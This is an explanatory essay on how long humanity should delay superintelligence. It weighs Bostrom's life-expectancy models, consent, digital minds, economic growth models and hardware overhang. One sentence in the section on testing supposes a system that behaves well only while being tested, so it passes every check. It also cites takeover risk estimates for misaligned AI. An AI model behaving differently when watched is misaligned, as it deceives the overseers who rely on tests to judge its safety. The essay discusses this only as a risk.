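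Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives. A grandmother may want superintelligence later than would be best for her because her grandchildren have time to wait, while her grandchildren may want it sooner than would be best for them because they don't want her to die. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. This argument covers love between living people, but not the wish for humanity to continue.

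Defenders of the person-affecting view reply that people don't behave as if they cared much about the distant future. Birth rates are falling across the world. Voters argue mostly about their own lives, and governments spend far more on present citizens than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change, while leaving debts to later generations. This is weak evidence, because many people also save too little for retirement, and we don't take that to mean they are indifferent to their own old age. Governments also plan nuclear waste storage hundreds of years ahead, even though the budgets are modest.

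Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested the question more directly in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* by surveying people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. They were then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad because it also destroys the future should choose the difference between the second and third. Only 23 per cent of the British participants and 19 per cent of the Americans did.

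So most people, unprompted, think mainly about the victims. But when Schubert and colleagues reminded people that humanity could have a long future if it survived, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to 50 per cent in Britain and 39 per cent in the United States. When the researchers told people that the future would be long and better than today in every conceivable way, the share rose to 77 and 67 per cent.

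The last version matters most here, because people who want to hurry towards superintelligence because they expect it to bring long and wonderful lives are describing a future of this kind. In that version, most participants thought that losing the future was worse than losing 80 per cent of the population.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of Americans asked about extinction on its own agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another group ranked eight issues and placed extinction sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and thought it would have to reach 30 per cent to become the top priority. For the median Chinese participant,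 the figures were 15 and 40 per cent.

The ranking gives some support to people who worry about the harm from delay, since health care and poverty came first. But a duty to protect future generations was among the reasons participants most strongly endorsed for thinking extinction bad. Neither survey included a question about whether people would accept a risk of extinction in exchange for a cure for ageing, so we can't tell from the results what launch date they would choose. Together, the answers suggest that most people care about the future of humanity to some degree, though much less than the impersonal view requires. A calculation that gives this concern no weight will produce a launch date that is too early by their standards.

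### Impatience and caution

Some people value a benefit less the later it comes, even if they are certain to get it. Economists call this pure time preference. For someone who counts only living people, it usually makes waiting more attractive, because the risk of dying in the attempt comes long before most of the extra centuries of life. An expected 1,400 years of life is worth 35 times as much as an expected 40 without discounting, but only about 1.8 times as much at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. However, Bostrom found that an impatient person prefers an earlier date if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, because they want the better life to start soon.

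On the impersonal view, discounting has the opposite effect. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that his conclusion could survive some discounting, but little of it survives a constant rate. At 1 per cent a year, a life lived 10,000 years from now counts for about 10⁴³ times less than a life today. Even 10³⁸ people living then would matter less than one person living now, which removes the reason for accepting a very long delay to gain a little safety.

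Aversion to risk favours waiting. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom explains that ten extra years mean more to someone who would otherwise die at 30 than to someone who would otherwise die at 1,390. With a typical degree of risk aversion, which he takes from health economics, a life 35 times as long is only about 14 times as good on the standard formula. Accounting for risk aversion lengthens the best delay in his models but doesn't change the general picture.

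Bostrom's adjustment covers how people feel about their own deaths. Someone might also object to a risk because everyone shares it. The certain death of 82 million people and a 1 per cent chance that all 8.2 billion die have the same expected toll, but the first leaves survivors to mourn and rebuild. Anyone who thinks this matters should want a longer delay than his models recommend.

### The old, the sick and the poor

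In developed countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has a 0.05 to 0.08 per cent chance of dying each year. They therefore have less than a 1 per cent chance of dying during a ten-year delay to superintelligence, and they gain if the delay makes it even slightly safer. An 85-year-old woman with heart failure will probably die during that delay. If she cares only about her own prospects, she should want superintelligence soon even if the risk is high. Someone who is poor or miserable also has less to lose and more to gain from a world of abundance.

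Bostrom bases an argument for speed on this difference. Many philosophers and policymakers are prioritarians, who think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. If the old, the sick and the poor want an earlier date and their interests get extra weight, the best date for society moves earlier. Bostrom points out that although poor countries have younger populations, people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so they have less time to wait.

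The argument depends on who counts as badly off. Counting people with few years left gives the old priority and moves the date earlier, while counting people who have lived few years so far gives the young priority and moves it later. Bostrom rejects the second measure. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same disease and will both die at 30, but there is a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim.

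One could also think that a life is more or less complete at about 70 and that further years add little. On this view, the old would gain little from superintelligence, while a failed launch could deprive the young of decades they would normally have had, so the best delay would be much longer. Bostrom thinks people hold this view only because old age today often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

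A more practical problem with the argument from priority is that it assumes the benefits would reach the people who need them most. Thousands of children die every day for lack of treatments that rich countries have had for decades, so inventing a cure does not guarantee that poor people will get it. In his paper, Bostrom sets aside the question of who would benefit. A prioritarian could reasonably want to see a plan for sharing the gains before accepting more risk in the name of the poor.

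### Who may take the risk?

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery. A patient decides whether to have surgery, but a few companies might make the decision about superintelligence for eight billion people, most of whom have never been asked.

Häggström opens his 2025 paper with a taxi driver waiting at a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks the family in the back seat whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström complains that Sam Altman, who was about to release OpenAI's GPT-5, had, unlike the driver, asked few or none of the people whose lives he thought the release might endanger.

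Doctors need a patient's informed consent, but this rule is hard to apply to the whole world. Almost no large project could go ahead if every person had a veto, but without one, some people will face the risk without having agreed to it. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He later added that, at a minimum, a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

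People differ in how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that everyone name the highest chance of extinction they would tolerate for the sake of advanced AI, and gave his own as 2 per cent. Häggström warns that companies could not apply such a limit to each model separately. If each release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 of them.

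A critic objected that Bostrom's analysis left out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom answered that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. Patients who have the final say still need to know the odds. He also expected the real decision to come from processes that are not fully legitimate, so people with some influence need to know which outcome to push for.

This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that anyone may act on the result. Someone could accept every number in Bostrom's paper, agree that an early launch would be best for most people alive, and still think a company must not go ahead without asking them, just as a surgeon must not operate on an unwilling patient for the patient's own good.

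Consent is also a problem for people who want a slowdown. A government that pauses AI doesn't ask permission from people with incurable diseases. Some would say that the pause harms them by forcibly blocking a cure. Others would say that the disease kills them, and that nobody has a right to a treatment that hasn't been invented. Only people who take the second position can easily demand consent for the gamble of developing AI but not for the delay. A world vote wouldn't satisfy everyone either, because half of the world's population is younger than about 30, and people who can wait would easily outvote people who can't.

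### Digital minds

If computers can have experiences, the effects on humans are only part of the question. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about "digital minds", which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible, a 20 per cent chance that somebody would create one by 2030, and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. The median forecast was also that, within five years of the first one's creation, digital minds could together have as much capacity for well-being and suffering as a billion humans. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take the subject seriously.

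On a strict person-affecting view, digital minds that do not exist yet give nobody a reason to speed up or slow down progress, but on the impersonal view they could matter more than anything else. The 10³⁸ lives in *Astronomical Waste* are all simulated, and without them the figure falls to 10²³. Bostrom assumed that these lives would be good. The experts were less sure and disagreed about whether the well-being of digital minds would be positive or negative overall. If developers create billions of minds that suffer in training or that people treat as mere tools, creating them sooner makes things worse.

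Caviola and Saad also asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good. They told participants to ignore whether anyone could enforce it, so the answers concern only whether it is desirable. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the median answer was 5. Only 8 of the 65 people who answered thought it would be bad.

Supporters of the moratorium mainly wanted time to prepare. Scientists could learn which systems have experiences and how to design happier ones, while governments built suitable institutions and the public got used to the idea of digital minds. A moratorium would also prevent a sudden boom in digital minds that competed with humans, and with each other, for energy and computing power. Some participants thought it would slow AI in general, giving safety researchers more time.

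Participants who saw drawbacks to the moratorium feared an overhang. By 2040 there would be far more computing power, so companies could create enormous numbers of digital minds as soon as the moratorium ended. People would also have missed the chance to make early mistakes while there were few digital minds and less was at stake. Others worried that countries outside the agreement would go ahead alone, or that a temporary ban would become permanent and prevent a great many good lives. A few thought that minds more like ours might be easier to align with human values, so banning them would push developers towards more dangerous systems.

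One argument for the moratorium was that people would lose little, because they could still benefit from AI that has no experiences. That is true only if somebody can tell which systems have experiences. Participants were unsure what a moratorium would cover and whether it would in practice require a much broader pause in AI. A broader pause would also delay any medical progress that depends on advanced AI, which would harm the people waiting for treatment.

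## How long a delay would be worth its cost?

A delay is worthwhile as long as each further year removes more danger than it adds. Philosophers and economists have built simple models on this idea to calculate how many years to wait. The results range from launching a technology immediately to waiting more than a century, depending on the numbers and aims they choose.

### Now or never

Bostrom starts by comparing launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He again assumes that success would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, while failure would kill everyone immediately. If the chance of failure is x, launching gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 if x is below 97 per cent.

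The threshold is high because the potential benefit is large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33 per cent. If it also made each year of life twice as good, the threshold would be 67 per cent.

The comparison leaves out the option most supporters of a slowdown want, which is to launch later, when it is safer. Someone can think a 50 per cent risk is better than never having superintelligence and still want to wait.

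An average also doesn't show how the extra years are divided among people. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk can represent the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. A launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people would then pass the test if the other 3 per cent each lived for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years (3 per cent of 1,400). Almost nobody would accept that trade, so a rise in average life expectancy can't be enough to justify a launch.

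### Waiting while the danger falls

Bostrom's next model lets people choose the date. Call the yearly death rate m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ after it. If a death rate stays constant, the average remaining life is one divided by that rate, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. Safety research makes the launch risk, p, fall at a steady rate r. If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect this many years of life:

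(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p) / m₁

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the years that follow.

To find the best date, compare launching at some moment with waiting slightly longer. Per year of waiting, people gain one year of ordinary life. They also gain r × p / m₁ years because the launch becomes safer. But some of them die before the launch and miss the long life after it, which costs m₀ × (1 − p) / m₁ years. The gains equal the loss when

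p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

It is best to wait while the risk is above this threshold and launch once it has dropped to the threshold. If safety research achieves nothing, r is zero and the threshold is 97 per cent, the same as in the now-or-never model. The threshold does not change over time, so people who repeat the calculation five years later will get the same launch date.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year. Then r is about 0.01 and the threshold is 69 per cent. The risk is already lower than that, so it is best to launch now. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is 0.105 and the threshold is 19 per cent, which the risk reaches after about 9.4 years. If it falls by 50 per cent a year, the threshold is 3.4 per cent, but the risk falls to that level in about 3.9 years.

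The middle rate gives the longest wait because faster safety research makes a lower risk worth waiting for but also brings it sooner. At 1 per cent a year, the first year of waiting cuts the risk by only half a percentage point, while one person in 40 dies. At 50 per cent a year, the risk falls so fast that further waiting soon stops being worthwhile. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives no wait if the risk falls by less than about 2.3 per cent a year. It gives the longest wait, about 9.6 years, if the risk falls by 7 or 8 per cent a year.

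Bostrom gives the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
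| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

One of his other figures seems to be a mistake. For a starting risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, he gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.

### How much the exact date matters

Missing the best date by a few years makes little difference to life expectancy. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, launching after 9.4 years gives people an average of about 910 more years of life, compared with about 875 after 5 years and about 885 after 14. But the chance that the launch kills everyone falls from 30 per cent after 5 years to 11 per cent after 14. So someone who cares mainly about living people, but also a little about whether humanity continues, has a good reason to choose a date well after the one the formula gives.

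The constant death rate also makes waiting look more harmful than it is. With m₀ at 1/40, 2.5 per cent of people die each year from the start. The actual figure for 2025 was about 0.8 per cent, because most people still have decades to live. If the death rate stayed at 0.8 per cent, the wait in the same example would be roughly 20 years instead of 9.4. But the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so a more realistic answer is somewhere between the two.

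Discounting, a better quality of life and risk aversion also change the result. In the same example, Bostrom finds that a discount rate of 3 per cent lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years, and a typical degree of risk aversion raises it to 8.4. When the risk falls by 50 per cent a year, the wait stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years under the same changes. But when the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, discounting alone changes the answer from launching now to waiting 29 years. The formula is therefore least reliable for people who expect safety research to be slow.

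### The same calculation for humanity's survival

Bostrom originally planned to work out the best date on the impersonal view as well, but he left that for future work that he says "might never get done". A simple version needs only a change of aim. Suppose that the aim is for humanity to survive, and that a successful launch would end the other threats to its survival. Until then, humanity faces a background hazard of h a year. The chance of surviving until the launch and through it is e^(−ht) × (1 − p). A year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by r × p but costs h × (1 − p), so the threshold becomes

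p = h / (h + r).

Damon Binder published an equivalent condition in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, h. The chance of a successful launch, 1 − p, grows at the proportional rate r × p / (1 − p), and setting that rate equal to h gives the same threshold.

The next table compares the two aims for a starting risk of 50 per cent. The survival figures come from putting two illustrative hazards into the formula above, not from Bostrom or Binder.

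| Yearly fall in risk | Longest lives for people now alive | Survival, hazard of 0.1% a year | Survival, hazard of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | 170 years | 3 months |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years | 17 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

With a hazard of 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent yearly fall in risk, the best wait is about 38 years, and the launch risk is then just under 1 per cent. The wait is four times as long as before, entirely because the assumed values are different. Even at today's death rate, more than two billion of the people now alive would die during those 38 years.

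How long to wait still depends heavily on the facts. If the background hazard is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the wait falls from 38 years to 17. When safety research is slow, the same difference in hazard cuts the wait from 170 years to three months.

Even this aim does not justify waiting forever. A constant background hazard would eventually destroy humanity, so any chance of a successful launch is better than none. In this model, a permanent ban makes sense only if people can reduce the background hazard towards zero without superintelligence.

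The case for waiting 38 years also assumes that safety research keeps cutting the risk by a tenth every year, which would make the launch 53 times safer by the end. If the easiest discoveries come first, progress will slow, and the last decades of the wait may achieve very little.

### A short pause at the end

Bostrom's later models allow the speed of safety research to change. He expects a burst of progress once the system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it in their work, but expects the burst to fade.

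In Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25 per cent over the following year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for the next five years, and only 2 per cent a year after that. These models also include the 3 per cent discount rate, the better life after launch and the risk aversion.

Suppose the system is five years away, and the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year until it arrives. The risk is about 39 per cent on arrival, 27 per cent after the first burst and 20 per cent a year after that. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches 20 per cent, after a pause of 1.3 years. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 per cent and five years if it starts at 95 per cent.

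The exact lengths reflect the assumptions more than they reflect AI itself. Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur because safety research suddenly slows at those points in the scenarios. Bostrom gives good reasons to expect a burst of progress, but the 70 per cent figure is an assumption. Even a 1.3-year pause may be longer than one company can manage, since he thinks the current leader is only a few months ahead.

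He also considers the case where people can speed up the system's development. In the same scenario, with a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best plan is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. The risk at launch is about 26 per cent instead of 20. This result depends on the unrealistic assumption that people could cut five years of development to nothing without making the system more dangerous. If hurrying led to careless work, moving fast at first would be less attractive.

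The best length for a pause also depends on how many people die during it. If a treatment for ageing arrived together with the system and cut the death rate to 1/1,400, the best pause in this scenario would be 6.3 years instead of 1.3. In another of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that the rate of decline from ageing will fall by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then do them less harm than waiting 10 years does now. Supporters of a slowdown therefore have a strong reason to support research on ageing. Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a treatment is, though it could change his answer more than most of the factors he models in detail.

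If instead the almost-finished technology makes the world more dangerous, for example by helping people design biological weapons, pauses should be shorter. If the death rate doubles to 1/20, the best pause for a starting risk of 20 per cent falls from about nine months to under four.

### Launching when the tests are good enough

In Bostrom's last model, unlike the earlier ones, the people choosing the date don't know how dangerous the system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its risk at that moment.

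A simple example is a test right at the start, when the average risk across the seven possibilities is 50 per cent. Passing lowers the estimate to about 20 per cent, and failing raises it to about 80 per cent. The tests are too crude to separate a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, but they are good at identifying systems very likely to cause a disaster.

With tests, it no longer makes sense to fix a launch date in advance. People should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. When the system is five years away, as in the earlier example, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. In another scenario, where the system already exists, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. The extra life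 before and after the earlier launch makes up for the added danger.

The gains from testing are small in this model, at most about 3.6 per cent, and they depend on assumptions that may not hold. Developers must be willing to wait when a system fails, even if they are losing money or a competitor is about to catch up. The system must also behave in tests as it would after launch. A system that behaved well only while people were testing it could pass every time and give its developers false confidence.

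### Accepting risk for faster growth

A delay also postpones economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for that growth. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), a summary for non-economists, explains the simplest version of Jones's model. Society can switch on an AI that makes the economy grow unusually fast but carries the same risk of extinction every year, and it decides in advance how long to leave the AI on. Growth stops once society switches the AI off.

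The best time to switch the AI off depends on how much people value staying alive compared with becoming richer. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If the economy grows by g a year and the yearly risk of extinction is d, keeping the AI on for another year is worthwhile as long as g is greater than d × v. As people get richer, v rises because extra consumption matters less to them.

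For example, suppose the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent, and v starts at six. Society should then switch the AI off when v reaches ten. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, that happens after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much as at the start and have accepted a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, it happens after four and a half years, when consumption is up by about 57 per cent and the total risk is about 4 per cent.

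Two people who agree about the danger and the growth can disagree about whether to accept a risk of 4 per cent or 33 per cent, only because they differ on how much good it does to make rich people richer. Economists can try to estimate this from how people behave today, but nobody has observed people becoming 55 times richer.

The answer is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. If the risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should never switch the AI on, because g divided by d is then five and v is already six. Using this kind of model to defend rapid progress therefore requires a much better estimate of the danger than anyone has.

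Bostrom also reports that Jones's results depend heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more, and that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. An extra year of healthy life is still valuable to someone who already has everything they want to buy. Bostrom counts mainly extra years of life, so he finds much higher risks acceptable than people who count only extra income.

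In the simplest version of Jones's model, waiting has no benefit, because the AI is just as dangerous whenever society switches it on. According to Bostrom, Houlden extends the model to include growth without AI and safety progress during a pause.

Discounting can lead to stranger conclusions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a benevolent planner who compares welfare with and without transformative AI. If the planner discounts the future, gains from faster growth now may outweigh extinction later, even if extinction is certain. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, everything more than 100 years away counts for only 5 per cent of total welfare. The planner would therefore accept certain extinction in a century if life until then were slightly more than 5 per cent better. Most people would find this appalling, which is a good reason not to apply an ordinary discount rate to human extinction.

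### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Bostrom weighs a delay against the people who die while waiting. A government may have less time than that calculation allows, because a rival could catch up. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise to keep both danger and delay within fixed limits. The hazard in any month may not exceed 4.9 per cent for the whole industry, or about 1.6 per cent for each of three leading companies. No stage of development may come more than 12 months late, which is how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

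The laboratory can keep both promises by first putting all its computing power into safety research for 12 months, during which that power quadruples. It can then follow its original development path a year late, using an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half. The other seven eighths go to safety research until development is complete.

With this policy, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers get no services for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise have received. That loss is fairly small because normal service has resumed by the end of the five years, when the AI is much more useful. The interruption might matter more to a company that had to survive those 30 months without customers.

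The 8 per cent figure assumes that safety research is 0.69 times as productive as in Gan's central case, the lowest productivity at which the policy meets both promises. In the central case, the same policy leaves a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The regulator could instead choose a policy with 7.5 months of safety research at the start. Customers would then lose less, 4.1 per cent of five-year services, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8 per cent.

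If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as in the central case, no policy can meet both the ceiling on danger and the limit on delay, so the regulator must relax one of them. With only the ceiling in place, one way of enforcing it would delay development by 25 months if productivity were half the central figure, and by 52 months if it were a quarter.

Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, so Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that independent safety assessments would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. The 75 per cent is also a judgement, and Gan cites much lower estimates. The forecasting group Samotsvety gives a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 per cent. The model shows what follows if the AI Futures Project is right, but a regulator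 can't use it to find out whether the real risk would be 75 per cent or 8.

The result also depends on whether early safety research still works on later models. If half of it stops working as the models become more capable, safety research would have to be more productive than in the central case for the policy to fulfil both promises. If development takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, customers lose 43 per cent of five years' services under the policy.

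Gan and Bostrom use the same basic test for a delay. In Gan's model, another month of safety research is worthwhile if it removes more future hazard than using the current model for that month adds. At the start of development, waiting is clearly worthwhile, because a month's pause removes about 0.119 of future hazard and adds about 0.002. Near the end, the current model is already dangerous and less future hazard remains to be reduced. With safety research at its usual share of computing power, a pause stops being worthwhile just before month 16 of 18.

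Gan's central case optimistically assumes that ordinary safety work cuts the hazard by 8.3 per cent a month, or 64 per cent a year. If a 75 per cent launch risk fell that fast, Bostrom's basic formula would give a wait of about 3.4 years. So even someone who counts only people now alive could want a longer delay than Gan's deadline allows. On these numbers, the fear that a rival will catch up limits the delay to a year.

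### Learning about harms

In Bostrom's and Gan's models, researchers make the technology safer. Other economists study a society that learns over time how harmful a technology is. Gan mentions two such studies of adoption, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, and *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) by Joshua Gans.

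Slower adoption can help a society that is still learning whether a technology is harmful, even if nobody makes the technology any safer. If it turns out to be harmful, fewer people and businesses will depend on it, so it will be easier to give up. How much delay is worthwhile depends on how the harms can be discovered. Society can wait for laboratory results if scientists can find the harms that way, but if the harms appear only when many people use the technology, delaying its use also delays the discovery. A limited release may then be better than either a ban or a rapid launch.

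Regulators may not know in advance how they will learn about the dangers. According to Gan, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, shows that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning. Like Bostrom's tests, this result favours a rule that responds to evidence over a fixed delay. Any such rule works best for harms that people can notice and survive, such as fraud or lost jobs. It protects against extinction only if weaker systems give a clear warning first.

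## Is slowing hardware the same as slowing AI?

Slower hardware would slow AI, but probably by much less than it slowed chips. AI also improves because companies buy more chips, use more of them for training and find better methods, and all of this could continue if chips stopped improving. Slower hardware would also hold back some kinds of AI more than others, so it could change which kind people build first.

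### Brain emulation or designed AI

*Slowing Moore's Law* compares two routes to machines as intelligent as people. One is whole brain emulation, in which engineers run a detailed software copy of a particular brain. This requires a great deal of computing power but no understanding of how the brain thinks. Gwern cites estimates ranging from 10¹⁸ operations a second, for a coarse model of the brain's networks, to 10⁴³, for a model of single molecules. On the trends of the time, supercomputers would reach the first figure by 2019 and the second by 2111.

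The other route is AI that people design from their own ideas. It might need as much computation as a brain, or far less if somebody finds methods that evolution missed. Faster hardware therefore helps emulation more than it helps designed AI, which benefits more from new ideas. Suppose emulation needs a thousandfold increase in computing power, while designed AI needs 25 more years of research on existing machines. If computing power doubles every two years, emulation arrives first, after 20 years. If it doubles every three years, emulation takes 30 years and designed AI arrives first.

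Gwern wants that order because many people consider emulations untrustworthy and dangerous, but leaves open whether they are right. Bostrom goes through the arguments in *Superintelligence*, and an online reading group's notes, *Superintelligence 27*, summarise them. Emulations might be safer because we know how humans perform and because a copied brain might keep human values. But humans are often not very nice, and a copy could be accurate enough to do useful work but not to preserve the original person's values. Engineers who only partly succeeded at emulation might also use what they learned to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows from the brain without copying a particular person's.

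Designed AI would probably follow emulation, so humanity would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. The second might be easier if fast-thinking emulations could supervise it. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably makes the first transition safer, but that its overall effect is unclear. Someone who doubts that humans can learn to control designed AI has more reason to want emulation first.

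The argument about order made sense in 2012, but designed AI has since turned out to need enormous amounts of hardware. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known AI data centre has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so the data centre's capacity is more than a thousand times the lower estimate for emulation.

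Nobody has emulated a human brain, however. If the lower estimate is right, computing power is no longer the obstacle, and slower chips would delay designed AI while brain researchers carried on, the opposite of what gwern expected. If the higher estimates are right, slower chips would delay emulation further, but designed AI is already so far ahead that it will almost certainly come first. Either way, the order of arrival is no longer a good reason to slow hardware.

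### Bostrom's other reasons

Bostrom's remaining reasons for regretting faster hardware do not depend on emulation. The simplest is that AI will arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Developers with more computing power can also rely on brute force, so they may build a powerful system without understanding it. Once the software works, it will have more hardware to run on, so it may improve too fast for people to respond. People will also find it harder to limit the hardware it can use. Finally, cheap hardware lets small projects compete, and Bostrom expected these to be less careful.

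He also saw some advantages in faster hardware. Very fast improvement makes it more likely that a single group or system ends up in control, which could prevent dangerous competition. Hardware also made the internet possible, and the internet enabled much of the discussion of AI risk, but he thought existing computers were probably good enough for such purposes. He judged that faster hardware is bad on balance on the impersonal view, but that concern for people now alive favours speed.

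His point about brute force still holds, since developers now train models whose inner workings they cannot fully explain. The worry about small projects applies less well today, because a few rich companies build the most capable models. But others are close behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best openly available model six to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber capabilities.

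Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in *Superintelligence 27*, thought Bostrom might underestimate the danger of waiting. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, but nobody has seen a sign of an alien civilisation. Some step between the birth of a star and the settlement of space must therefore be extremely hard, an idea known as the Great Filter. If that step lies ahead of us, something tends to destroy civilisations like ours. The cause is probably not an AI that takes over and spreads through space, because we would see that too. Other dangers, especially those that could strike before advanced AI arrives, would then deserve more weight.

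One participant replied that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet. Another pointed out that the dangers we know about do not seem nearly deadly enough to explain why we see no alien civilizations, which suggests that the hard step is behind us. Given these replies, the argument is only a weak reason to hurry.

Amodei also questioned whether anyone can tell when a society has enough hardware. People in the 1800s probably thought they had plenty of machines, and people in the 1960s may have thought the same about computers. This is a good reason to expect faster chips to bring benefits that nobody can yet name, but it does not show that those benefits would outweigh an increase in the risk from AI.

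### What builds up during a freeze

"Overhang" originally referred to Bostrom's worry about plentiful hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) says the first human-level AI might then be copied onto cheap computers everywhere, until AIs outnumber people. In arguments about pauses, the word now means a backlog that allows a sudden jump when the pause ends.

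A freeze on training could create such a backlog. Suppose governments forbid companies to train larger models for two years, while chip makers carry on as before. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year, so the same budget would buy 2.2 times as much computation when the freeze ends. Companies would also keep buying chips to serve customers. Total AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, and two years at that rate would multiply it by almost seven. Once the freeze ended, companies could immediately switch chips from serving customers to training a much larger model.

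The largest training runs would not automatically return to the old trend after the freeze. Without it, they would have grown 25-fold in two years. To catch up at once, a company would need to spend about 11 times as much on training as before, or take many chips away from paying customers.

A pause could also make cheating faster if computing power keeps growing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled a pause during which computing power doubles every six months, growing 16-fold in two years. A country six months behind that secretly resumes development needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it cheats at the start, but only 5.74 months if it cheats after two years. Its own research is then four times as fast, because Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. The time falls only by about half because the country initially gets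 81 per cent of its progress from copying the leader, which extra chips do not speed up.

A chip freeze should create less overhang than a training freeze of the same length, because no stock of better chips builds up while it lasts, and companies can use any new training method as soon as they find it. Chip designers might have better designs ready when the freeze ends, but factories would still need time to produce them. The main danger is that companies without faster chips would search harder for efficient methods, and that some of these would work even better once computing power started to grow again.

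### Do technologies catch up?

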